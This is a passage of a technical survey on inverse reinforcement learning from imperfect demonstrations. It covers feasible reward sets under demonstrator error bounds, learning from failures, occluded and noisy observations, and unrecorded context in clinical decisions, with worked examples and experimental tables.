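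In a problem with one state, three actions and a true reward of (1, 0, 0), demonstrator A splits its choices equally between actions 1 and 2, and demonstrator B between actions 1 and 3. Each earns 0.5 on average, while the best policy earns 1, so an error limit of 0.5 is exact for both.

| Candidate reward | A's gap | B's gap | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | no |
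| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| (0, ½, ½) | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | yes |

The limits exclude rewards that give action 2 or action 3 more than two thirds of the total. They allow the reward to be split between those two actions, even though action 1 then earns nothing, because each demonstrator still takes a rewarded action half the time.

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of feasible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's limit is below the largest gap that any still-feasible reward would give that demonstrator. With A alone, the reward (0, 1, 0) is feasible and gives B a gap of 1, so adding B, whose limit is 0.5, shrinks the set. Adding a second demonstrator with A's behavior and limit removes nothing. Kim and colleagues also offer a simpler test. The set must shrink if the new limit is below the share of occupancy that the new demonstrator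 places on unvisited pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. B's limit is above this threshold, which is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, but B still shrinks the set, so the test is sufficient but not necessary.

### When the surviving rewards are close to right

Kim and colleagues measure the error of a whole set by the largest gap that any feasible reward assigns to the truly optimal policy. For A and B the error is 2/3, which the reward (0, ⅔, ⅓) produces. Kim and colleagues prove two upper bounds on this error, both of which assume that the limits do not exclude the rewards the learner is trying to find.

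The error is at most the distance between a demonstrator's occupancy measure and the optimal one (the sum of the absolute differences), plus that demonstrator's limit. The bound also holds for a weighted mixture of demonstrators, with their limits weighted in the same proportions. For A and B the bound is 1.5, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. Adding a demonstrator C, who has a limit of 0.2 and takes action 1 80% of the time and each of the other actions 10% of the time, lowers the bound to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the actual error to 0.25. C also eliminates the split reward (0, ½, ½), which would give C a gap of 0.4, above its limit.

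The coverage guarantee needs no demonstrator who is nearly optimal. It rests on an identity that holds under any candidate reward:

demonstrator's gap = optimal policy's gap + optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator.

Suppose a candidate is wrong by more than δ, meaning that it gives the truly optimal policy a gap above δ. If the optimal policy also outperforms some demonstrator k by more than ε_k − δ under this candidate, then k's gap exceeds ε_k and the candidate is infeasible. The theorem's condition ensures that such a demonstrator exists for every candidate that is wrong by more than δ, so the error of the set is at most δ.

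"Coverage" here requires more than having seen every action. A and B together take all three actions, but under the split reward the optimal policy earns 0 while A and B each earn 0.25, so the argument does not apply. No one can check the condition in advance either, because it depends on the optimal policy, which the learner does not know.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Even a set with zero error contains the constant reward, under which all policies are equally good, so a further rule has to pick a reward or a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that most methods take any reward that fits, which works only if that reward happens to be close to the true one. With A and B, such a method might return the split reward, and the planner would then never take action 1.

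A cautious user can instead choose the policy whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest. For A and B, that policy takes action 1 with probability 5/9 and each of the others with probability 2/9, and it loses at most 4/9 whichever feasible reward is true. A less cautious user can plan with the uniform average of the feasible rewards, which is about (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), and so take action 1 every time. This is correct in the example, but it would lose 2/3 if the true reward were (0, ⅔, ⅓).

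An average reward depends on how the rewards are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, a common choice, makes some policies more likely than others before any data are seen. They remove this bias by bounding the values that a reward produces instead of the reward itself, which also gives the average a simple formula. For an optimal expert, the average is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a softmax expert, it is log π(a | s), which at the fork gives −0.31 for a road that drivers take 73% of the time and −1.31 for the other. In simulations that reversed the directions of the arrow actions, planning with these rewards largely reproduced the expert's actions, even though they now moved the agent the opposite way. The formulas do not extend to demonstrators for whom the learner knows only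 a bound on their errors.

The best rule also depends on what the reward is for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, intersect the sets of rewards consistent with each kind of evidence, such as a demonstrator whose error is bounded and a comparison of two trajectories. They then minimise the worst-case loss for the intended use. If the remaining loss is too large, the user knows to collect more evidence.

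Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy known to be much worse. With A, B and a baseline that acts at random, this rule gives (1, 0, 0). They also suggest adding constraints. For example, requiring one demonstrator to outperform another by at least a stated amount rules out the constant reward directly.

### Comparison with maximum entropy and ranking methods

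The proof that maximum entropy IRL can stay wrong uses one state and two actions, where action 1 is truly better. One good demonstrator takes action 1, say, 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. The others always take action 2 and have a limit of 1, which constrains nothing. No feasible reward favours action 2 by more than about 0.01, however many bad demonstrators there are. Maximum entropy IRL fits everyone's choices at once, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. With β = 1 for everybody, two bad demonstrators make the fitted reward favour action 2 by about 0.7. Giving them a lower β raises the number required. The proof assumes that each β is fixed beforehand, so it does not cover methods such as IRLEED that estimate precision from the data.

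The same example shows a weakness in the feasible-set method. With a random baseline, the selection rule returns a reward of roughly (0.495, 0.505), because the two bad demonstrators make action 2 more common than it is under random choice. The truly optimal policy has a gap of only 0.01 under this reward, but a planner would take action 2 every time. The rule requires a bad baseline, and random choice is better on average than these three demonstrators. The user therefore needs to know something about the baseline as well as the limits.

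For ranking methods, the proof uses three actions and a true reward of (1, 0, 0). One demonstrator always takes action 1, two almost always take action 2, and one always takes action 3. The learner receives three correct comparisons, each placing one of the first three demonstrators above the last. Two of these comparisons favour action 2, and the T-REX loss ends up giving that action the entire reward. However, the data omit the comparisons between the optimal demonstrator and the two who take action 2. Adding them would move the entire reward to action 1, so the failure comes from the incomplete ranking. The feasible-set method is given an error limit of 0 for the optimal demonstrator, which is strong information because it identifies that demonstrator as optimal.

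Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 shortcut portals. Demonstrators ignored the portals they did not know about. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the gap of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

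| Portals known | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One each, all different | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One each, all different | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most striking, because no demonstrator in that series was good overall and maximum entropy IRL gained almost nothing from the extra demonstrators. However, the measure is lenient, because a constant reward would score a perfect 0 and, as the two-action example showed, a low score does not guarantee that a planner would behave well.

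The language-model test had the same structure. Arithmetic problems required chains of one to five calls to five tools, and each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder for the rest. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, then checked whether it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Some of the feasible-set method's advantage may come from the baseline, which consisted entirely of the placeholder that demonstrators wrote when they were wrong, and so gave the method a direct hint about what an error looks like.

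### Where the limits come from

Someone has to supply the limits used so far. A limit that is too high keeps the true reward but rules out fewer of the wrong ones. If A and B had limits of 1, every reward in the example would be feasible. A limit that is too low is worse because it can exclude the true reward. Limits of 0.4 exclude the true reward (1, 0, 0), which gives both demonstrators a gap of 0.5, but allow the split reward and the constant reward. No solver will report a conflict, because the constant reward satisfies any set of limits.

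The difficulty is that a gap is measured in units of the unknown reward. Lap times bound a racing driver's gap only if speed is what the driver cares about. Poiani and colleagues show that a limit can sometimes be derived without the reward, provided that the cause of the error is known. If a demonstrator has the expert's reward but plans with discount factor γ′ instead of γ, the gap is at most

2 |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

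With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.85, this bound is 6.7, while the largest possible gap is 10. With γ′ = 0.8, the bound is 10, so it excludes no possible gap. They derive a similar bound for a demonstrator who plans with a slightly wrong transition model.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with high values and lowering them while watching performance on validation data. This requires an independent measure of performance. Their experiments used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the optimal one, so they did not test what happens when a user tries to set each demonstrator's limit accurately.

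A graded score makes the exact cut-off less important. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of an expert who eats a muffin when cake is also available. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. Neither is feasible if the expert is optimal, but the first nearly explains the choice. Lazzati and colleagues therefore score each reward by the gap between the expert's performance and the best possible performance under that reward. This scoring also helps with large problems. They prove that learning the whole feasible set can require observing the expert's choice in every state, even when the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their algorithm tests one reward at a time and avoids this requirement.

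### Learning from failed demonstrations

Failures are often plentiful, for instance when someone learns a task by trial and error, and can be easier to produce on purpose than successes. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), extended maximum causal entropy IRL to learn from both successes and failures. To make the policy match the feature expectations of the successes and differ from those of the failures, they add a term Σ w_k z_k to the objective, where z_k is the difference between the policy's expectation of feature k and that of the failures, and w_k is a weight. The fitting procedure focuses on the successes first and the failures later, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains. In tests on simulated and real-robot data, the method learned faster and generalised better than the version without failures,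 especially when successes were few. Someone must label the failures, and the reward must be linear in known features. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the linear reward with neural networks.

Failed demonstrations can also constrain the reward. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive half-spaces of rewards from optimality conditions and use them to include failed grasps in Bayesian IRL. A failure can be defined as a demonstration whose gap is at least some amount L. Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible set of rewards for demonstrations whose gap lies between a lower and an upper limit, and any lower limit above zero excludes the constant reward.

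Lower limits are harder to work with, however, because a failure implies that a better choice exists but doesn't identify it. Suppose a demonstrator splits its choices equally between two actions whose rewards sum to 1, and its gap is at least 0.25. Then one action has a reward of at least 0.75, but it could be either. The feasible set therefore has two separate pieces, which a single linear program cannot describe. Demonstrations from an optimal expert resolve this. If the expert takes the scenic road at the fork and a failed trip along the dull road has a gap of at least 0.5, the learner can conclude that x − y ≥ 0.5.

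## Demonstrations with hidden or noisy steps

Recordings of demonstrations can be faulty even when the demonstrator sees everything and acts well. Under *occlusion*, the learner cannot see some steps, as when a guard walks behind a partition. Under *sensor noise*, it has a reading for every step, but some readings are wrong, as when a camera records a blemished onion as a good one. With *missing actions*, it sees the states but not what the demonstrator did in them. For example, a video may show a hand closing on a ripe tomato but not how hard the hand squeezes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a separate problem, in which information is absent from the whole dataset.

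### When a gap does no harm

In the softmax model, each recorded choice has probability π(a | s), whatever happened at other steps. If the chance of losing a step depends only on the state, the recorded choices are still a fair sample of what the demonstrator does in that state. A learner that multiplies their probabilities and ignores the missing steps loses precision but adds no bias. For example, if a phone fails to record one trip in five at random, about 73% of the recorded trips still take the scenic road.

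Gaps in the data bias the fitted preference when they depend on the choice made. If poor reception on the scenic road destroys half the records of trips along it, about 36 scenic and 27 dull trips survive out of every 100. The scenic share then falls from 73% to 57% and the fitted preference x − y from 1 to 0.3, however many trips are recorded.

Methods that match feature totals are more sensitive to missing steps, because they compare the demonstrator's total with the model's prediction for a whole trajectory. If tunnels hide half of a motorway drive, the record contains only half the motorway miles, and the learner infers that the driver avoids motorways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* (Bogert, 2016) notes that deleting incomplete entries or filling them with averages can work when gaps are rare and scattered. Both approaches fail when the same part of the environment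 is always hidden, because the demonstrator may be going there for the reward.

For smooth control problems, *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) gives a test of whether the visible part of a demonstration is enough to recover the feature weights. The test applies to one unbroken stretch of an optimal trajectory in a deterministic system with known dynamics. The learner can ignore what came before the stretch, because the first visible state summarises it, but must account for what came afterwards, because the demonstrator chose its visible actions partly for their later effects. The method represents this hidden future by one unknown number for each of the n state variables, which measures how much the later cost would change if that variable changed at the end of the stretch. The optimality conditions then become linear equations in these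 n numbers and the r feature weights. If the matrix of these equations has rank r + n − 1, they have only one solution up to scale, and it contains the right weights.

Each visible step adds one equation per control input. In a test with three weights, two state variables and one input, the learner therefore needed at least four steps, and its estimates settled after about 20 of the 100 steps. Methods without the extra unknowns needed 25 steps if the visible stretch began at step 1 and 60 if it began at step 3. When it began at step 6 or later, their estimates settled at (0.018, −0.382, 0.924) instead of the true weights, (0.507, 0.845, 0.169), until the visible stretch included the end of the trajectory.

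### Using only the visible steps

Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi's algorithm IRL* removes the mismatch in feature totals by requiring the model to reproduce the demonstrator's totals over the visible states only. The hidden states stay in the model and can still carry reward, so the learner can infer something about them from how the demonstrator moves towards them.

Several rewards may match the visible totals equally well but differ in the hidden area, so the fitting problem no longer has a single best answer. IRL* also cannot use the usual gradient and instead relies on a slower search that tries out sets of weights. It requires the same states to be hidden in every trajectory, which rules out a moving camera. On random problems with six states, Bogert found that error grew smoothly as more states were hidden, and that policies were still fairly accurate when only a few were.

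In the main test, a robot had to get past two others that were patrolling the corridors of an office building. It watched them from a hiding place with a limited view, inferred each guard's reward, computed the resulting policy, predicted the guards' future positions, and planned a route to its goal out of their sight. Bogert assumed here that the success rate of the guards' movements was known, but relaxed this assumption in other tests. The guards sometimes met and had to squeeze past each other, which Bogert modelled as a brief game separate from their individual goals.

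In 200 simulated runs on a small map and 400 on a larger one, the learned policies became more accurate as more of the patrol became visible. The intruder's success rate generally rose too, and with enough observation it matched that of an intruder that knew the guards' policies. Without the model of meetings, a better view did not reliably help, because the learner saw more encounters between the guards and had to explain them as part of each guard's own goal. Ten trials with real robots for each observation time gave success rates close to the simulated ones.

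### Averaging over the hidden steps

In 2016, Bogert, Doshi and two colleagues proposed a second response, which fills each gap with every possible completion, weighted by its probability. It is based on the principle of latent maximum entropy, which extends maximum entropy to problems with hidden variables, as Arora and Doshi explain. Their algorithm, HiddenDataEM, is a form of expectation-maximization. Let Y be the visible part of a trajectory, Z a possible completion, and f_k(Y, Z) the total of feature k along the completed trajectory.

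1. The E-step uses the current weights θ to compute the expected total of each feature, F_k = Σ P(Z | Y, θ) f_k(Y, Z), summing over completions Z, and averages it over the recorded trajectories.
2. The M-step runs maximum entropy IRL with these averages as the demonstrator's feature expectations, which gives new weights.

Suppose a guard disappears behind a partition and comes out three steps later. He may have used a passage with three carpeted steps or a storeroom with one carpeted step and two tiled ones. If the current weights are 0.69 for a carpeted step and 0 for a tiled one, the passage has a total reward of 2.08 and the storeroom 0.69. Their exponentials are 8 and 2, so the hidden paths have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The expected counts are

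carpeted steps: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

tiled steps: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

A learner that deleted the gap would enter 0 for both, and the M-step would then lower the carpet weight only because the carpet is out of sight.

The completions depend on the weights that the algorithm is trying to find, so an early guess can confirm itself. Add a third route, in full view, with two carpeted steps and one tiled, and suppose the guard takes it on one trip in ten. With a carpet weight of θ and tiles fixed at 0, the model gives the two hidden paths a combined probability of

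(e^(3θ) + e^θ) / (e^(3θ) + e^(2θ) + e^θ),

which equals the observed 0.9 at both θ = 2.18 and θ = −2.18. Either the guard loves carpet and nearly always uses the passage, or he hates it and nearly always uses the storeroom. Starting from θ = 0.69, the E-step assigns most hidden trips to the passage, the M-step raises θ to 0.92, and later rounds take it to 2.18. Starting from −0.69, the algorithm ends at −2.18.

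For this reason HiddenDataEM needs several runs from random starting weights and keeps the solution with the highest entropy. Here the two solutions have equal entropy, so restarts can reveal the ambiguity but not resolve it. If the guard also made a few visible choices between carpet and tile, one solution would fit better, but a single run could still stop at the worse one.

The E-step can also be slow. With five hidden cells, four actions and six hidden steps, there are up to 20⁶, or 64 million, ways to fill the gap. An algorithm that passes through the gap once forwards and once backwards needs only about 6 × 20² = 2,400 basic operations in each direction. But with two robots hidden at once, the 20 combinations of cell and action become 400, and the number of operations rises 400-fold. For the patrols, Bogert therefore used Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws small parts of the hidden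 path at random, given the steps on either side.

In a simulated test, a drone watched a fugitive cross a grid towards a safe sector. When trees hid the column that contained both the safe sector and a penalty sector, maximum entropy IRL with the hidden steps left out failed badly, because the features that mattered never appeared in its data. HiddenDataEM and IRL* did about equally well. With the whole grid in view, IRL* did best, since many of the five-step trajectories ended before the fugitive reached the goal. When the drone moved and the hidden sectors changed from one trajectory to the next, HiddenDataEM was the only usable method, and its error fell as the number of trajectories grew.

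A harder test used demonstrations with missing actions. A person sorted balls into two bins, gripping the soft clay ones gently and the hard ones normally, while cameras recorded the hand's position but not its force. Gentle grips took slightly longer on average, but the times overlapped considerably. A robot arm then sorted 24 balls, 12 of them soft, with each method's learned reward.

| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
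|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL, gaps deleted | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| IRL* | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| HiddenDataEM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, given the true grips | 23 | 1 | 0 |

HiddenDataEM did as well as a learner that knew the grips, because its transition model linked grip to timing. If both grips had taken equally long, the averages would have contained no information about which one the person preferred.

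### Learning while the data arrive

Because an intruder watching a patrol cannot wait indefinitely for an answer, Bogert stopped each run of HiddenDataEM on the patrols after 25 minutes, used no restarts and allowed at most seven rounds of EM. The best version resampled one guard's state and action together and matched or beat IRL* in most conditions. Versions that resampled larger blocks ran out of time in most runs under heavy occlusion.

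Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid starting again whenever new data arrive. Their algorithm keeps the previous weights as a starting point and updates the feature averages by

F = (n_old × F_old + n_new × F_new) / (n_old + n_new),

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of earlier and new trajectories. Only the new trajectories need an E-step. The saving has a price, because the algorithm never revises the completions it made with its early, poorer weights. Its guarantee that new data will not lower the likelihood holds only when the earlier trajectories far outnumber the new ones.

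In the patrol simulation, the incremental version became about as accurate as the batch version, which reprocesses everything, and ran up to four times faster. The batch version timed out in more than half of its runs at low visibility and in 10% at full visibility. Its success rate never exceeded 40%, while the incremental version reached about 65% at full visibility. Time-outs explain only part of that difference, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

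They also prove a bound on how much data the method needs, though it is too loose to guide an intruder. With everything visible, K features and n trajectories, the log-likelihood under the learned weights is within ε of that under the true weights, except with probability at most

2K exp(−n ε² (1 − γ)² / (2K²)).

For the patrol's six features, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, reaching 95% confidence takes about 39,500 trajectories. When steps are occluded, sampling their completions adds further error.

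### Noisy readings

Sensor noise can make a consistent demonstrator look careless. Suppose half the onions on a conveyor are blemished, and a worker puts every blemished onion in the bin and leaves every good one on the belt. If the camera mislabels 30% of the good onions and 30% of the blemished ones, then 30% of the onions labeled good go in the bin. A softmax learner that treats the labels as correct infers only a mild preference of log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 for leaving good onions on the belt, although the worker always leaves them there.

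The remedy is to model the sensor. Kris Kitani and colleagues did so in 2012 with hidden-variable inverse optimal control, which adds the probability of each reading u, given the true state, to the maximum entropy model. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes it, the result is a joint distribution over states and readings. In a deterministic environment it has the form

P(path, readings) ∝ exp(total reward of the path) × Π P(uₜ | sₜ), multiplying over time steps.

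Suppose a blurred camera behind the partition indicates the storeroom, and the chance of such an image is 30% if the guard is in the passage and 70% if he is in the storeroom. The weights are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the passage path and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the storeroom path. The passage is still more likely, at 63%, but the expected number of carpeted steps drops from 2.6 to 2.26. Bogert doubted that Kitani's model would work for a demonstrator who goes completely out of view. His own forward-and-backward calculation treats a hidden step as a reading that every hidden state is equally likely to produce.

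Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, combine occlusion and noise in a Bayesian method called MMAP-BIRL. It looks for the weights with the highest posterior probability after summing out everything the learner did not see. For each recorded trajectory, the likelihood is

Σ P(s₁) Π P(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where the sum runs over all possible true trajectories, the product runs over time steps (without the transition term at the last one), and oₜ is the learner's reading. At a hidden step, the reading's term drops out. The algorithm multiplies the likelihoods of all the trajectories by a prior on the weights and climbs the gradient of the result. To keep the sum manageable, it searches from both ends of each gap for completions that could have happened.

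EM also climbs the likelihood of the visible data, but in alternating steps, so summing out the gaps does not remove false peaks. The prior can help to choose between peaks. In the carpet example, a bell-shaped prior centred on a weight of 1 would favour 2.18 over −2.18.

Suresh and Doshi compared their method, MMAP-BIRL, with a version of HiddenDataEM to which they had added the same sensor model. In the fugitive problem, both methods' errors grew as occlusion rose from 10% to 40%. MMAP-BIRL's error was much lower throughout and grew more slowly, especially when 30% of readings were noisy. Both methods then learned from 12 recordings of a person sorting onions. Passers-by hid an average of four steps per recording, and about 30% of the readings were wrong. A robot arm used each learned policy to sort 50 artificial onions.

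| Method | Blemished onions in the bin | Good onions in the bin | Good onions left | Blemished onions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAP-BIRL | 23 | 2 | 18 | 7 |
| HiddenDataEM with sensor model | 16 | 10 | 15 | 9 |

MMAP-BIRL handled 41 of the 50 onions correctly and HiddenDataEM 31. MMAP-BIRL's precision, the share of binned onions that were blemished, was 92%, against 62% for HiddenDataEM. MMAP-BIRL also learned more than ten times faster on this task, though it had been slightly slower on the fugitive problem. The arm used its own camera while sorting, so some of the mistakes may come from its vision rather than the learned reward. Suresh (2024), in *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes later demonstrations of an onion-sorting robot in a real processing shed.

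Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) avoid reconstructing trajectories in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*. They point out that a common way of fitting costs to noisy data gives inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however much data the learner collects. Their method needs only certain averages over the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and it can correct these for noise. If the squared distance of a robot arm from its target averages 4, and the sensor's error has a variance of 1, the recorded average is 5, and subtracting 1 restores the right value. The learner then looks for a cost function under which no action beats the optimal value and the demonstrator's actions, on average, attain it. Both conditions are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is convex and needs no restarts. They prove that the estimates converge to the true cost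 as the data grow and the approximation becomes finer. The proof assumes an optimal demonstrator, a reading at every step, and noise that is independent of the states and actions.

All of these methods require knowledge of how the noise behaves. The same record of labels and placements can come from a careful worker filmed by a camera that errs 30% of the time, or from a worker who errs 30% of the time filmed by a perfect camera. Calibrating the camera separately, on onions whose condition is known, distinguishes the two cases.

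### States without actions

Most videos show what happened but not the actions that caused it. If the reward depends only on states, the missing actions are only a small problem for a maximum entropy learner, because it can count the features without them. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods that imitate a demonstrator from states alone into four categories: supervised learning, reaching goals taken from the demonstrations, rewarding the learner by a fixed measure of its similarity to the demonstrations, and matching the demonstrator's state or transition frequencies.

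One supervised method infers the missing actions. The learner tries out actions and uses the results to train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts an action from the states before and after it. The learner then uses the model to label the demonstrations. Collecting the training data can take a lot of trial and error, which is risky on real machines. The method also fails if two actions lead to the same next state. For example, a gentle grip and a firm grip both lift the ball, and HiddenDataEM could tell them apart only by the timing.

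In frequency matching, the learner instead tries to move from each state s to each next state s′ as often as the demonstrator does. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's, and the learner receives a higher reward for transitions that look like the demonstrator's. Matching only the states visited is not enough, because an agent that runs clockwise round a circle visits every point as often as one that runs anticlockwise, even though the two never make the same transition. Some methods still match only states, because a slow robot cannot reproduce the transitions of a fast one. Others, as Burnwal and colleagues note, first identify which demonstrated transitions the learner can make.

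This kind of matching produces an imitator, but the reward it uses is not the demonstrator's. For an ideal classifier, the reward for a transition is

log(demonstrator's frequency / learner's frequency).

Once the learner moves exactly as the demonstrator does, this is zero for every transition, so a planner in a new environment could not use it to choose between routes.

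## Information the demonstrator had or lacked

*Unrecorded context* is information that guided the demonstrator throughout but is missing from the dataset, even when the dataset has an accurate reading for every step. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient looks grey, but the hospital's records have no column for that impression. Unrecorded context is harder to repair than occlusion because no step in any trajectory includes the missing variable. A learner that overlooks it mistakes good decisions for errors. Under *partial observability*, by contrast, the demonstrator itself cannot see the true state and has to act on a guess. If the learner ignores this, it may infer that a doctor values tests for their own sake, when the doctor ordered them because the results were needed.

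### Competent decisions that look like errors

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues give a clinical example of unrecorded context in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for everyone else. Doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose the better treatment, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure.

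A softmax learner with β = 1 fits a reward for B that is log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.1 higher than the reward for A, and treats the quarter of decisions in favour of A as mistakes. A planner that maximises this reward gives B to everyone, which is wrong for 25% of patients. Copying the doctors' frequencies by giving A to a random quarter of patients is worse, because it is wrong for 37.5% of all patients.

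It is impossible to tell from the records alone whether a doctor made an error or had a reason that was not recorded. Benac and colleagues therefore assume that the doctors are competent and calculate how much information must be missing from the records for the doctors' choices to make sense.

### The smallest sufficient perturbation

Let xₙₜ be the recorded observation at step t of trajectory n, and aₙₜ the action. The method gives each trajectory a hidden factor zₙ, which stays fixed from start to finish and stands for everything relevant that the dataset omits. It then solves

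minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖ over the factors zₙ and the reward parameters θ,

subject to Σ distance(aₙₜ, π(xₙₜ, zₙ)) ≤ ζ,

where π is the optimal policy for the reward and ζ is the total mismatch allowed between the policy and the recorded actions. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL, which can reduce the mismatch only so far. A stricter ζ forces some of the factors away from zero. At ζ = 0, each zₙ could simply encode the trajectory's whole sequence of actions, so the aim is to find how much less would do.

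The size of zₙ means nothing until its effect on the reward has a fixed scale. Suppose the reward of action a is φₐzₙ + ψₐx. Dividing every zₙ by 1,000 and multiplying every φₐ by 1,000 leaves all rewards unchanged, so the perturbation can be as small as one likes. Benac and colleagues therefore use

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙₖₐ, summing over centres k.

Here r̄ is a base reward that all trajectories share, and κ(x, μₖ) = exp(−‖x − μₖ‖² / 2σ²) is a bump of height 1 around the point μₖ in the space of recorded observations. One unit of zₙₖₐ adds one unit of reward to action a at μₖ and less at points farther away. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, counted once per trajectory however many decisions zₙ affects.

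In the clinical example, the base reward favours B by 1.1. Giving each patient's actual treatment a probability of 95% requires a reward gap of 2.9 in favour of that treatment. This takes a perturbation of 4.0 for a patient with low pressure and 1.8 for any other, or 2.4 on average. Perturbation sizes are comparable only between fits with the same β. Benac and colleagues set β to about 3.3 throughout, and at that value the same probabilities would need an average perturbation of only 0.7.

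Training has two phases:

1. With every zₙ at zero, the algorithm fits the base reward and the action values by soft IRL. It has no transition model, so it penalises violations of the soft Bellman equations on the recorded transitions.
2. It freezes the base reward and fits the perturbations and their centres, with a penalty on size. The action values may also change, but a further penalty keeps them close to their phase 1 values when zₙ is zero, so that any improvement in fit has to come from the perturbations.

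### What the perturbations detect

In three simulated navigation tasks, the learner saw only the agent's position, while a hidden variable determined which way the agent should turn at certain places. The cancer simulator involved 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and the researchers hid some of the patient's measurements. The intensive-care data came from 1,684 admissions of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians could give these patients fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table shows how many recorded actions the fitted policy matched. The navigation results include only the places where the hidden variable mattered.

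| Task | Learner's information | Matched by ordinary IRL | Matched with perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden variable | position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden variables | position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | all but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
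| Cancer | two tissue measures and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The perturbations grew with the amount of relevant information that was missing. Adding a second turn did not change them when the same hidden variable governed both turns, and weak predictors barely changed the result in intensive care. The method also showed where information was missing. When the learner was given only time in the cancer simulator, the largest perturbations fell around months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL had failed.

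The higher match rates are weaker evidence because the algorithm fits each zₙ to the same actions that zₙ is then used to explain. The method also does not recover the missing variable. In the navigation tasks, the perturbations formed two or four groups that matched the hidden contexts, but such groups are unlabelled. A large perturbation at month 9 could reflect a scan result, a symptom or the patient's wishes.

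### Were the experts near-optimal?

The method would produce the same perturbations if B were always better and the doctors chose A by mistake. Its output measures missing information only if the experts were near-optimal. The simulated experts were near-optimal because the researchers generated them that way. For the intensive-care data, Benac and colleagues assume the clinicians were near-optimal and offer no independent check. Adding all the recorded variables cut the average perturbation from 13.66 to 5.63, so clinicians' decisions were clearly related to those variables. However, clinicians can respond to a variable consistently but badly. The remaining 5.63 may reflect bedside impressions, mistakes or differences between clinicians. A method that estimates skill, such as IRLEED, would attribute the same variation to low precision, and one that clusters trajectories by intention would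 attribute it to different goals.

Repeated decisions for the same patient provide some evidence of whether doctors are responding to an unrecorded trait or making errors. If a lasting trait makes A right for a patient, competent doctors will choose A whenever the same recorded state recurs. Doctors who err at random will choose a mixture, which a fixed zₙ cannot reproduce unless time or another recorded variable separates the decisions. But a consistent bad habit looks like a response to a lasting trait, and a hidden condition that changes from hour to hour looks like random error. A stronger test would measure the suspected variable in new patients and check whether it predicts treatment and whether patients do better when treatment follows it.

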